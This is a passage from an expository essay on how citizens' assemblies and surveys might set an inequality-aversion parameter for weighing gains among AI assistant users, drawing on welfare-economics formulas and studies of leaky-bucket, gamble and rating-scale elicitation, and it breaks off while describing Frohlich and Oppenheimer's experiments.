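# Deliberative Assemblies Choosing Distributive Principles for AI Systems

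## The distributive choice and the public panels that might make it

Most changes to an AI assistant's training help some users more than others, and some help one group at the expense of another. A distributive principle is a rule for weighing these gains and losses according to how well off the affected users already are. Developers act on some such principle whether or not they write one down.

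One proposal is to let a mini-public choose the principle. A mini-public is a small group that organisers select to resemble a population, and its members learn about a question, discuss it and give a verdict. AI companies have asked groups of ordinary people about chatbot behaviour since 2023, but as far as the published record shows, none has asked them to put a number on the extra weight the worse-off should receive. Much of the evidence on that question therefore comes from surveys, experiments and citizens' juries outside the companies.

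### Two policies and one number

Suppose a developer can train an assistant under either of two policies, and the assistant serves two groups of equal size. Policy A leaves the first group at a wellbeing level of 2 and the second at 10. Policy B leaves them at 4 and 7. Compared with A, B gives the worse-off group 2 more units and the better-off group 3 fewer. Whether B is better depends on how much more a unit of wellbeing matters for the worse-off group than for the better-off group.

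Economists handle such questions with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's levels of wellbeing into one score for ranking outcomes. A widely used family is the isoelastic one:

W = Σ u^(1−α) / (1−α)

Here u is one person's level of wellbeing, Σ sums the terms for all persons, and α (alpha) is the inequality-aversion parameter. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithmic form W = Σ ln u replaces it. For α above 1, the term u^(1−α) shrinks as u grows, but dividing by a negative number reverses this, so more wellbeing always means a higher score.

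The parameter α determines how much more a small gain counts when it goes to someone who is worse off. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) explain that the value of a small gain is proportional to u^(−α), where u is the level of the person who gains. With α = 0, the gain counts the same for everyone. With α = 1, it counts five times as much for someone at level 2 as for someone at level 10, and with α = 2, it counts twenty-five times as much.

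The same ranking comes out of the power mean, an average with an exponent p = 1 − α:

M = ( (1/N) Σ u^p )^(1/p)

N is the number of people. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean is used there (for two people, the square root of the product of their levels). The power mean is easy to interpret because it is the level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual outcome. It gives the two policies the following scores.

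| α | p | Score of A | Score of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.00 | 5.50 | A |
| 0.38 | 0.62 | 5.42 | 5.42 | about equal |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.24 | 5.40 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 4.47 | 5.29 | B |
| 2 | −1 | 3.33 | 5.09 | B |
| without limit | −∞ | 2.00 | 4.00 | B |

At α = 0 only the sum matters, and A wins by 12 to 11. At α = 1 the ranking follows the product of the levels, and B wins by 28 to 20. The ranking switches from A to B at about α = 0.38, so a panel that settled on 0.3 would be choosing A, and one that settled on 0.5 would be choosing B. The median that Layard and Oparina estimate for the British public, 0.48, is slightly above the switch point and so favours B.

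That turning point depends on the numbers in this case and is not fixed by the principle. If the better-off group were nine times as large as the worse-off one, the loss of 3 units would fall on many more people, and B would be preferred only when α is about 2.4 or higher. Someone can therefore favour B in the first case and A in the second while holding the same value of α.

AI research already uses the formula. *Projection Optimization* (2025) uses a weighted power mean, with p at most 1, to combine several reward functions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses the power mean to score whole policies in reinforcement learning with several objectives. *Optimal Voting* (2026), a study of voting rules, also allows p above 1, which corresponds to a negative α. The extreme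 case is "maximax", which counts only the best-off person's level. The paper describes maximax as largely a measure of unfairness and includes it mainly because it is a special case of the power mean.

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows how α, the parameter for aversion to inequality, can change an assistant's behaviour. In its model, users fall into two clusters with mostly opposite tastes. The assistant knows how tastes are distributed across the population but not which user it is serving, and each question takes the user some effort to answer. When α is zero and the minority cluster is small enough, the best policy is to ask nothing and serve the majority's taste, so minority users regularly get the wrong output. Using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the paper finds that welfare is highest with four questions at α = 0, nine at α = 5 and ten,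 the full set, at α = 10. In the theoretical model, however, where the effort of answering a question cancels out the benefit of one correct guess, very high values of α bring the best number back down to zero. The paper assumes that a planner supplies α but leaves open who the planner should be.

### Four positions

Utilitarians rank outcomes by total or average wellbeing, so they set α at 0 and choose A. They may still direct help to badly-off people, but only because such people are often easier to help.

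Prioritarians give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. The philosopher Derek Parfit brought this view to prominence. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) compares the worse-off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a gain to the first group matters more because that group is at level 2, not because the second group is better off. A large enough benefit to the better-off can still outweigh a small one to the worse-off. Any α above 0 expresses a view of this type, and prioritarians disagree about how large α should be.

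Parfit uses Thomas Nagel's case of a family that can move either to a city, where its disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where its healthy child would flourish. He puts the healthy child's welfare at 20 and the disabled child's at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has both the higher utilitarian sum, 34 to 30, and the higher product, 225 to 200. On the isoelastic curve, the city comes out ahead only once α passes about 1.9, so choosing it requires a much stronger priority to the worse off than B requires in the assistant case. Parfit warned that his figures suggest a precision that does not exist.

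Egalitarians, in the sense used here, think inequality between people is bad in itself, beyond its effect on any one person. Nearly all of them also care about how much wellbeing there is, and balance the two. They differ from prioritarians in facing what Parfit named the Levelling Down Objection. If the second group under policy A falls from 10 to 2 and nobody gains, inequality vanishes, so an egalitarian must hold that the change is an improvement in one respect, whereas a prioritarian sees no improvement at all. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive, and some egalitarians accept the implication.

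Maximin ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off person. It is the limit of the formula as α grows without bound, and writers often associate it with John Rawls. Under maximin, B is better because 4 is more than 2, and 2.1 for both groups is better than 2 for one and 1,000 for the other. If the worst-off fare equally well under both options, a refinement called leximin compares the second-worst-off, and so on upwards.

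### Why one curve can serve two motives

A prioritarian and an egalitarian may disagree about why one distribution is better than another and still agree on every ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the result behind this, the Decomposition Theorem, which covers rankings that depend only on the pattern of wellbeing and meet two conditions. First, moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none is lost and the gap between them narrows. Second, tiny changes in people's wellbeing never overturn a clear verdict. Any such ranking can be expressed as total wellbeing minus a measure of inequality.

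At α = 1, Policy A has a total of 12 but a power mean of only 4.47, so it is as good as an outcome in which both groups stand at 4.47 and the total is 8.94. The difference, 3.06, can serve as A's penalty for inequality. Policy B has a total of 11, an equivalent total of 10.58 and a penalty of 0.42. A prioritarian ranks the policies by giving more weight to units at the bottom, and an egalitarian ranks them by subtracting each policy's penalty from its total. Both rank B above A because the arithmetic is the same.

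Philosophers disagree about how far egalitarian and prioritarian rankings overlap. Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, distinguishes the reasons for a social preference from its content, and argues that some egalitarians and prioritarians can therefore share a ranking. Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, goes further and argues that any measure suitable for one theory is suitable for the other. One of her arguments is that a measure passing either of two minimal tests passes both. The egalitarian test requires a measure to score a population higher if one pair of its members fares more equally and all else is equal. The prioritarian test requires it to favour raising the worse-off of two people when either could gain the same amount. Her claim does not cover maximin, which responds only to the lowest level.

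Broome (2015) replies in *Equality versus Priority* that prioritarians and egalitarians can rank prospects differently when outcomes are uncertain. Voorhoeve (2015) describes the example in *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality versus Priority*. Under the first prospect, Ann and Bob both end at 1 or both end at 2, with equal chances. Under the second, one ends at 1 and the other at 2, with equal chances of who gets which. Each person's prospects are identical in both cases, so Broome's prioritarian is indifferent, while an egalitarian who cares about results prefers the first because Ann and Bob are sure to end up equal. Fleurbaey answers that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how to evaluate risk.

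The equivalence is convenient for a public panel because members who care about hardship and members who care about gaps can vote for the same α without settling their differences. However, the chosen α does not show which motive prevailed, and a developer who must choose between uncertain outcomes may need to know. No value of α can represent the view of those Parfit calls strong egalitarians, who think an outcome can be worse on balance because it is less equal, even if it is worse for nobody. At every value of α, W rises whenever one person gains and no one loses.

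### What α leaves open

Choosing the isoelastic family commits a panel to rankings that do not depend on scale. Doubling every figure in the example, to 4 and 20 under A and 8 and 14 under B, leaves the turning point at 0.38. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) rejects this feature for cases like medical triage. Hospitals in normal times tend to treat the sickest first, but crisis guidelines direct scarce ventilators to the patients most likely to survive. The paper constructs criteria that become more utilitarian as a society's overall welfare falls and move towards maximin as it rises. It also describes the reverse pattern, in which priority for the worst-off grows in bad times. A panel might reasonably want either pattern, but a single α cannot produce them.

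The levels also depend on how wellbeing is measured. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, treat the wellbeing measure as a separate component that converts outcomes into numbers that can be compared between people. Those numbers might record satisfaction with life, the fulfilment of preferences, health or, for an assistant, something as narrow as how useful people find its answers. Parfit also leaves the content open but insists that each unit be an equal benefit, whoever receives it. Money does not meet that test, since an extra hundred pounds usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A utilitarian can favour the poor for that reason alone, so a survey meant to measure aversion to inequality may pick up this effect instead if it asks about money.

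Whose wellbeing counts is a separate decision. Discussions of prioritarianism generally include all human persons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls problematic because it leaves out animals. For an assistant, the people counted could be its paying users, all its users, or everyone its answers affect, including people who never use it. In the example, a third group of non-users at level 1 could determine which policy ranks higher if only one policy harmed them, even if a panel had chosen α carefully.

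Finally, the formula needs a wellbeing scale with a true zero. *Prioritarianism and Climate Change* (Adler and Treich 2015) lists the choice of a ratio scale, on which "twice as well off" is meaningful, among the normative choices that the standard prioritarian formula requires. The zero on a 0-to-10 questionnaire is arbitrary, and adding the same amount to every level can reverse the ranking of A and B even if α stays the same.

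### Three ways of asking the public

No measurement of users will reveal the right α. Layard and Oparina call the choice an ethical question without a scientific answer, and they survey the public because governments need to know what people think. AI developers turned to public input out of a related worry. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Both documents state how the models should behave, and employees had drafted the early rules. In 2023 both companies voiced unease at how much developers were deciding, and began testing ways to involve outsiders. The available methods fall into three kinds, which differ in what they could contribute to a question like A against B.

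A citizens' assembly or citizens' jury starts with briefing papers, expert witnesses and a question set by the commissioning body. Organisers choose the members by sortition, a lottery usually stratified so that the panel matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear and question the witnesses, deliberate, and make joint recommendations. A jury is smaller than an assembly, often with 12 to 30 people. It could choose one of the two policies and give its reasons, state a principle in words, or give a value or range for α. Of these, only a value could go directly into the formula. On its own, a preference for B shows only that α is above 0.38.

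A deliberative poll may recruit participants in much the same way, but it uses a questionnaire. Participants answer it, read briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then answer it again. The poll produces two sets of individual answers and the change between them, but no joint recommendation. If the questionnaire contained an elicitation instrument (a question or task whose answers convert into a value of α), the poll would yield one value per person, and someone other than the participants would have to combine these into a single figure. The method used to combine them can decide the result. For example, three participants with values of 0, 0.3 and 1.5 have a median of 0.3, which favours A, and a mean of 0.6, which favours B.

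Public drafting of rules begins with a draft text or a set of short statements about how the model should behave. Participants, often online, vote on the statements and in many designs add their own. This gives a level of support for each statement, and staff then select, merge and reword the statements into a document that can guide training. Many drafting exercises have no learning phase or discussion, and some admit anyone who turns up, so they do not always count as mini-publics. They also produce statements rather than a numerical value for α. Nearly everyone might support a statement that the assistant should take particular care of those it serves worst, but that statement is compatible with both an α of 0.1, under which the developer would train policy A, and an α of 3, under which it would train policy B.

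## Asking lay people for an inequality-aversion parameter, and whether they understand it

Few people could say whether their inequality-aversion parameter, α, is 0.4 or 4, so researchers infer it from people's answers to trade-off questions. The trade-off may involve money lost in a transfer, a choice between two societies, a gamble, or the importance of helping people at different levels of wellbeing. These methods give very different values of α, and many respondents find the questions hard.

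### Transfers that lose money on the way

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. Someone with α = 0 sees no reason to transfer money if any of it leaks out. People with a higher α accept larger leaks.

Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007), in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, turned this idea into a survey question. They posted a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 Finns aged 18 to 75, and 45% replied. One question proposed a higher tax on everyone with a disposable income above 3,300 euros a month, to benefit people with less than 800. High earners might respond by working less, and administration would cost money, so only part of each 100 euros would reach the poorer group. In one version, this was 25 euros. Respondents could answer yes, no or "I do not know".

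To get from an answer to α, recall that a small gain to someone with income x has a social value proportional to x^(−α). Taking 100 euros from a rich person therefore costs 100 × (rich income)^(−α), and delivering r euros to a poor person is worth r × (poor income)^(−α). The transfer breaks even when these amounts are equal:

r / 100 = (poor income / rich income)^α

In the Finnish figures, the richest tenth had about four times the average income of the poorest tenth. If 25 of the 100 euros arrive, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is (1/4)^α, so α = 1. Someone who would accept the transfer only if at least 40 euros arrive has an α of ln 0.40 / ln 0.25, or about 0.66.

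Each Finn saw only one version, so each reply gives only a bound on α. A yes to the 25-euro version means α is at least 1, and a no means it is at most 1. Pirttilä and Uusitalo assigned the versions at random and compared the groups. When 50 euros arrived (α = 0.5), 30% said yes, 36% said no and the rest could not say. Because opponents outnumbered supporters even in this version, Pirttilä and Uusitalo place the median α below 0.5.

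The size of the leak hardly affected the answers. Support for the transfer fell from 30% to 24% as the amount arriving dropped from 50 euros to 1.50. The formula implies that anyone who accepts 1.50 has an α of at least 3, but it seems more likely that many of these respondents were voting on whether the rich should pay more tax.

In *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999) had earlier asked students in Australia and Israel leaky-bucket questions. Their estimates of inequality aversion were well below the values economists usually assume; Pirttilä and Uusitalo report medians between 0.1 and 0.2. The students' answers generally fitted a constant α less well than a welfare function based on the Gini index, in which the weight on a gain depends on the recipient's rank in the distribution, not on how far apart the incomes are.

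*Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, a published comment, objects that the students could not perceive inequality as either function measures it, and that the design forced them to behave as if they liked inequality. If that is right, the very low medians reveal little about the students. However, the Finnish survey asked a different question and also found a median below 0.5, so the student design cannot be the only source of low values.

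Moving from policy A to policy B is a leaky-bucket transfer, since it takes 3 units from the better-off group and delivers 2 to the worse-off one. The break-even formula gives an α of about 0.25 for these figures, but the ranking switches at 0.38. The formula is accurate only for small transfers, because a large transfer narrows the gap as it proceeds, so later units carry less extra weight than the first ones. Estimating α from a question about large transfers therefore requires comparing the whole outcomes.

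### Choices between societies

With a second instrument, people choose between two complete distributions, such as A and B. The Finnish questionnaire included a choice like this between two results of a wage negotiation. Under the first, a low earner gets 1,570 euros a month, a person with average income 2,340 and a high earner 3,480. These figures resemble actual Finnish wages, though respondents did not know this. Under the second, average pay is higher and the gaps are wider. In one version the three people earn 1,280, 2,580 and 5,190 euros, which Pirttilä and Uusitalo calculated so that someone with α = 1 would be indifferent between the two results. Other versions used figures corresponding to α = 0.5, 2 and 3.

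A majority preferred the more equal wages in every version, from 72% at α = 0.5 to 58% at α = 3. The median α on this question is therefore above 3, but the same respondents' median on the transfer question is below 0.5. Of the 505 people who opposed the transfer, 63% preferred the more equal wages, and the rank correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.08.

Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may support fair wages while resisting unconditional payments to those who are not working. Respondents may also have been wary of change. In both questions, the more popular definite answer leaves Finland roughly as it is, with no new tax and wages close to existing ones. A respondent who recognised the wages and simply preferred the status quo would appear to have an α below 0.5 on one question and above 3 on the other.

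Studies elsewhere show the same gap. Pirttilä and Uusitalo cite an experiment in which Swedish students chose between societies. Their median inequality-aversion parameter was between 1 and 2, about ten times the leaky-bucket medians. *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* reports values close to zero from leaky-bucket questions and much larger ones from choices between distributions. Both methods use questions about money, so the fact that money is more useful to the poor cannot explain the gap.

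### Gambles over whole lives

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked about life satisfaction instead. They recruited 300 people in the UK through the online platform Prolific. Participants read descriptions of five lives, ranging from a person who loves their job and exercises almost every day to one who is too ill to work and always lonely. The median ratings of these lives on a 0-to-10 scale were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

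Participants then chose between two policies, for example one that gave everyone the life rated 6 and one that gave some people the life rated 8 and the rest the life rated 4. They would live under the policy too, without knowing in advance whether they would gain or lose. At first, the unequal policy gave 1 person in 2 the worse life. Anyone who refused it saw the same choice with the risk lowered to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to one in a million.

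Suppose someone refuses at 1 in 5 but accepts at 1 in 10. Cooper and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two, about 0.14, as the break-even probability p. At this probability, p times the value of the loss equals (1 − p) times the value of the gain. The loss therefore weighs (1 − p)/p, or about 6.1, times as much as the gain, although both are two-point moves on the scale.

The median ratio was 6.1 in each of the three policy gambles between living states. When participants made similar choices about their own medical treatment, the median was 2.2, the value for someone who refuses a gamble at 1 in 2 and accepts it at 1 in 5. The measure is coarse, since the next possible value above 6.1 is 30.6. When one of the outcomes was death, the median in the policy gamble was 30.6, and some participants refused every such gamble.

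The ratio differs from α, and no single α can reproduce the results. On the isoelastic curve, a ratio of 6.1 corresponds to an α of about 3.2 for the lives rated 2, 4 and 6, but about 6.9 for those rated 6, 8 and 10. A fixed α implies that people become less cautious about a two-point loss as levels rise, but the median participant was about as cautious near the top of the scale as near the bottom.

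Gambles also mix aversion to inequality with dislike of risk, because participants might lose out themselves. Someone who cared only about their own prospects would give the same answers about society as about their own life. In the gambles that did not involve death, 73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, so self-interest does not seem to explain all of their answers. The two attitudes were still correlated, at 0.62.

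A further problem is that people often treat tiny probabilities as larger than they are. To test the effect of this, Cooper and colleagues calculated what level of satisfaction, shared by everyone, would be as good as the actual UK distribution. Mean satisfaction in the UK is 7.45. On the median curve for societal choices, the equivalent level was 5.69, so the median participant would accept a 1.76-point drop in average satisfaction to make everyone equal. When they applied a correction that assumes people treat a one-in-a-million chance as 2,000 times more likely than it is, the largest such drop across their four calculations fell to 0.74. The correction extrapolates from research on probabilities of 1% and above, so its size is uncertain.

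### Rating each step of the scale

Layard and Oparina criticise indirect methods for relying on complex hypothetical choices, and their own survey asks people to rate improvements directly. YouGov ran it in August 2025 with 2,068 UK adults, a sample representative by age, gender, social grade and ethnicity. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They then read how the UK population answers that question, and that policymakers have to set priorities because budgets are limited.

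The main task fixed the importance of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100 units. Respondents then rated each of the seven higher one-point steps, the last being from 9 to 10, by setting a dial between 0 and 100. Layard and Oparina started at 2 because few people in the UK report a lower level, which makes such lives harder to imagine. The table gives the median answers and the weights implied by α = 0.48, with the lowest step again set at 100.

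| Step | Median answer | Weight implied by α = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

If the weight on a gain is proportional to u^(−α), the logarithm of the weight falls along a straight line as the logarithm of u rises, and α is the steepness of that line. The weights at the two ends of the scale, 100 at level 2 and 49 at level 9, give a rough estimate of ln(100/49) / ln(9/2), or about 0.47. Layard and Oparina fitted a line to all the answers that respondents chose freely, using median regression to limit the influence of extreme answers, and found α = 0.48 with a standard error of 0.013.

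Their checks of the fit support the isoelastic curve overall. But in the middle of the scale, between levels 4 and 7, the median respondent gives improvements 8 to 10 units more weight than the curve predicts. A developer whose policies mainly affect people in that range could use the median answers instead of α.

The answers also give a ranking of A and B without any curve. Moving the worse-off group from 2 to 4 is worth 100 + 83 = 183 units, while moving the better-off group from 10 to 7 loses 60 + 50 + 49 = 159. B therefore ranks higher, as it does at α = 0.48.

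That result is less secure than the small standard error suggests. Including the fixed step from 2 to 3 in the regression lowers α to 0.39, well within one standard error of the switch point of 0.38. The main estimate leaves out 353 answers of zero because zero has no logarithm, and recoding them so they can be included gives 0.42. Ordinary regression, which estimates the mean, gives 0.62. All four estimates favour B, but 0.39 does so only narrowly.

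### How far the instrument moves the result

Layard and Oparina compare these figures with earlier work on income. Most estimates from transfer questions lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and those from choices between societies run from 1 to over 3. Their own estimate of 0.48 is at the upper end of the range from transfer questions.

They also compare their results with the gambles. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in their survey but only about 2 in the gambles. The gamble figure is based on the median ratio over all the non-fatal policy choices, 4.0, which makes each higher two-point step worth a quarter of the one before it (100, 25, 6, about 2). Other ways of combining the participants' answers put the last step at 7.4 or 12.8, and the higher figure includes a correction for small probabilities.

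The next table applies these findings to the choice between A and B. The switch point is 0.38 when the groups are equal in size and about 2.4 in the unequal case.

| Instrument | Value of α | Groups of equal size | Better-off group nine times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers of income with a loss | 0.1 to 0.5 | A or B | A |
| Rating steps in life satisfaction | 0.48 | B | A |
| Choices between societies, on income | 1 to over 3 | B | A or B |
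| Gambles over lives | no single value | B | A or B |

In the last cell, the ratio of 4.0 favours B, because nine times the loss at the top is less than the gain at the bottom. The corrected figure of 12.8 favours A, because nine times 12.8 exceeds 100. With groups of equal size, only the transfer questions leave the choice between A and B undecided. With groups of unequal size, a panel that rated steps would choose A, while one that compared societies might well choose B. Whoever selects the instrument can therefore influence the panel's decision.

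### Whether respondents understood the question

After the rating task, Layard and Oparina asked whether the questions made sense and how easy they were to answer. They then estimated α separately for each level of response.

| Answer | Share: "make sense?" | α | Share: "how easy?" | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not at all / very difficult) | 21% | −0.10 | 16% | −0.09 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.36 | 17% | 0.39 |
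| 3 | 20% | 0.43 | 27% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.68 | 19% | 0.64 |
| 5 (completely / very easy) | 27% | 0.61 | 21% | 0.51 |

On the question about sense, which measured reported understanding, 34% of respondents chose one of the two lowest answers. The estimates for those two answers, −0.10 and 0.36, favour policy A with groups of equal size, while the estimates for the other three answers favour policy B.

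People who understood less may really care less about the badly off, or they may have given uninformative answers that look like indifference. Someone who sets every dial to the same number gets α = 0, whether they are a utilitarian who counts all gains equally or didn't understand the task. Random settings also average out to about zero.

The second reading fits the lowest group better. People who struggled tended to give the same value at every level, and sincere utilitarians are unlikely to be concentrated among those who said the question made no sense. Layard and Oparina therefore suggest that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality.

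This does not mean that the true figure is around 0.6. Respondents with a university degree rated the questions 0.69 points clearer on the five-point scale than those with the least education, after adjustment for other characteristics. People who found the questions clear might therefore hold different views from those who did not, even if everyone understood equally well, and excluding confused respondents would disproportionately remove less-educated people. In addition, α falls from 0.64 to 0.51 between the fourth and fifth levels of reported ease, perhaps because some people who found the task very easy had given it little thought.

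To check comprehension, Cooper and colleagues had twenty people complete a pilot on a supervised video call. They took 29 minutes on average, compared with 23 in the unsupervised main sample. The two groups did not differ significantly in their tolerance of risk or in how well the model predicted their choices. This is reassuring, but a sample of twenty could easily miss a moderate difference.

Some participants had trouble with the gambles. About 17% of the main sample did not complete both the personal and the societal sets, and some said that they lacked context, found it hard to decide for others or disliked choices about death. Completion was higher, at 90%, for the gambles that did not involve death. The model of personal choices met the usual standard for a good fit for 53% of participants. For the rest, the estimated curve only loosely summarizes their choices.

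### Extreme answers about health

Poor understanding is suspected of raising α in health surveys. *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, by Cookson and colleagues (2018), part of a line of research by economists at York and elsewhere, describes a standard questionnaire about two groups, such as rich and poor, with different quality-adjusted life expectancy (years of life, with years in bad health counting for less). Respondents repeatedly choose between reducing the gap and improving total health.

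Many respondents, sometimes a majority, appear unwilling to trade any reduction in inequality for a gain in total health. Always favouring the poor group implies an infinite α. Some respondents would even reduce the rich group's health when the poor group gains nothing, an answer that no value of α fits. They may be strong egalitarians in Parfit's sense, or they may have noticed only that one option is more equal.

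These surveys produce very large estimates of the parameter. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a systematic review, covers fifteen studies, of which eight found aversion to health inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. It reports values of 10.95 and 28.9 from two studies that described the groups as rich and poor, and 5.76 to 7.63 from one that described them neutrally.

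Such values look less extreme given how small the health gap is. The review also converts α into the relative weight on a small health gain to the worse-off group. An α of 10.95 gives that group about 7 times the weight of the better-off group, and an α of 28.9 gives it about 166 times. Both conversions imply that the better-off group has only about 19% more lifetime health. When two groups are this close, even a moderate priority for the worse-off group requires a large α.

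For the same reason, a developer cannot take α from one field and apply it in another. In the A and B example, the better-off group's level is five times the worse-off group's. With α = 10.95, a small gain at level 2 would count about 45 million times as much as an equal gain at level 10. Few of the people whose answers produced 10.95 would likely endorse that weighting.

*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, which used the same standard method, warns that respondents may think in categories and pay little attention to baseline health or the size of the inequality. Answers to the Finnish leak question show a similar pattern. If people answer roughly the same way whatever the gap, α will depend on the gap the researcher chose.

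Respondents who struggle may give whichever answer is easiest on a given instrument. With dials, the easiest answer is the same number everywhere, which gives α = 0, and with two health programmes, it is always the programme for the poor, which pushes α towards infinity. Pooling results from several instruments would not reliably cancel these errors.

### Whether explanation and discussion help

Cookson and colleagues tested two aids to understanding, a video animation and a questionnaire that gave respondents feedback. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson and colleagues (2017) used the animation and found an α of 10.95, compared with 28.9 in an earlier English study without it. They describe the animation as a "slow thinking" intervention and say it may reduce the share of people who give extreme answers.

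The fall from 28.9 to 10.95 would cut the weight on the poor group's gains from about 166 to 7, which would change many health decisions. The animation may not have caused the fall, since Robson and colleagues list it as one of several differences between the studies that could explain the gap. Even at 10.95, the public's aversion to health inequality remains strong, so the evidence does not suggest that explanation makes people utilitarian.

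Citizens' assemblies and juries also rely on discussion, which may help with some parts of the task and hinder others. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) studied 43 people without technical knowledge of AI, 31 in eight groups and 12 on their own. Participants considered an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to score job-seekers' chances of finding work. They received 36 printed explanations of the system, answered four factual questions about a fictional job-seeker, and decided whether the agency should deploy it. The study did not concern distributive principles.

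People working alone answered about three out of four factual questions correctly on average, compared with about two for group members. For one question, participants had to work out which band the job-seeker's score fell into. Several people working alone calculated the score exactly, but no group did. One group of university graduates tried, lost track of which weights to use and settled for an estimate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because those working alone had 20 minutes for the questions instead of 15, and nearly all of them had degrees.

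The groups were better than people working alone at interpreting the information. Members explained points to one another and drew on their own experience. People working alone often said they missed hearing other views. In one group, a participant who had supported the algorithm changed sides after seeing that it favoured men over women, and two others followed. In another, members with reservations voted for deployment partly to reach agreement.

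The study is also a reason to be cautious about self-reported understanding. Most participants rated their understanding the same before and after the explanations, although many said in conversation that it had improved. Schmude and colleagues suggest that people judge their understanding against the information they have, so learning more also shows them how much they had missed. The ratings in Layard and Oparina's survey could have the same problem, since someone who saw how much the dials implied may have found the task less clear than someone who set them quickly.

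This suggests that members of a panel on α could first answer the numerical questions individually, with feedback on what their answers imply, and then discuss whether they accept those consequences. No study described so far has tested that sequence with distributive questions about AI. A convincing test would randomly assign some respondents to the sequence and compare both their α and the consistency of their answers with those of the other respondents.

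### Cases and ranges in place of a parameter

A panel could also choose between policies without seeing α. Suppose its members compare policies A and B three times, and only the size of the better-off group changes between comparisons.

| Size of the better-off group | Choosing B implies |
|---|---|
| Same as the worse-off group | α above 0.38 |
| Three times as large | α above about 1.4 |
| Nine times as large | α above about 2.4 |

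Someone who chooses B in the first case and A in the other two has an α between 0.38 and 1.4. The answers also provide a check that the dials lack, because some combinations of answers fit no value of α. For example, no α fits a member who chooses A when the groups are equal in size but B when the better-off group is nine times as large, since B's losses weigh more when that group is larger. Such a member may have misread a case or may hold a principle that the formula cannot express. Asking for reasons would help to show which.

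Layard and Oparina give a case that would also be easy to put to a panel. One policy moves 1,000 people from level 2 to 3, and another at the same cost moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Preferring the first implies an α above about 0.29. Under their median weights, the first policy scores 100,000 units and the second 75,000. People can discuss that choice without algebra, and can object if the descriptions leave out something that matters to them.

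Concrete cases also have weaknesses. The Finnish questions were both concrete, yet they produced medians that were very far apart. Vivid details, such as a tax or a wage negotiation, can lead people to answer based on opinions about work and government that have nothing to do with α. Bare numbers avoid this, but "level 4" means little until someone describes such a life, as Cooper and colleagues did. Cases about an AI assistant would need similar descriptions of what it is like to be served badly or well.

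A panel might therefore see the same trade-off in several settings, such as medical information, help with schoolwork and benefit claims. If its members choose consistently across them, the developer can have some confidence in the implied range of α. If their choices change with the setting, a single value of α would hide this, and it would be better to ask for separate guidance on each use. The panel would also need to see at least one extreme case, such as a tiny gain for a few badly-off users at the expense of a large loss for millions of others. This would test whether members who always favour the worse-off accept what maximin requires.

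The main objection to a range is that it leaves the developer some discretion. Training that uses the formula needs one number, and a range from 0.38 to 1.4 settles the case where the groups are equal in size but not one where the better-off group is twice as large. Staff could then pick whichever value supported a policy they already preferred. A single estimate also involves discretion, though less visibly. Analysts of the UK survey could defend 0.39, 0.48 or 0.62, depending on how they treat the fixed step and whether they want the median or the mean. With a range, the developer can at least check whether a policy wins at both ends, and return to the panel if it does not.

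## What people choose when they deliberate about distribution

The survey respondents answered alone, mostly in well under an hour, and few stood to gain or lose from their answers. Members of a panel would debate before deciding. Political scientists have studied something close to this since the 1980s by letting small groups choose the rule that sets their own pay. Most groups choose a guaranteed minimum and then let the average rise freely, which no value of α describes.

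### Groups that set their own pay

John Rawls argued that people who did not know their place in society, a condition he called the veil of ignorance, would choose maximin. The economist John Harsanyi imagined much the same condition but concluded that they would maximise the average. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested two of Rawls's predictions: that a group in this position would agree unanimously and that it would choose maximin.

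The project grew. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report on 98 sessions at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. Each session brought together five students, who read about four principles:

- maximise the income of the poorest class (maximin);
- maximise the average income;
- maximise the average once everyone has a stated minimum (a floor constraint);
- maximise the average while keeping the gap between richest and poorest within a stated limit (a range constraint).

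A group that picked a floor or a range also had to name the amount.
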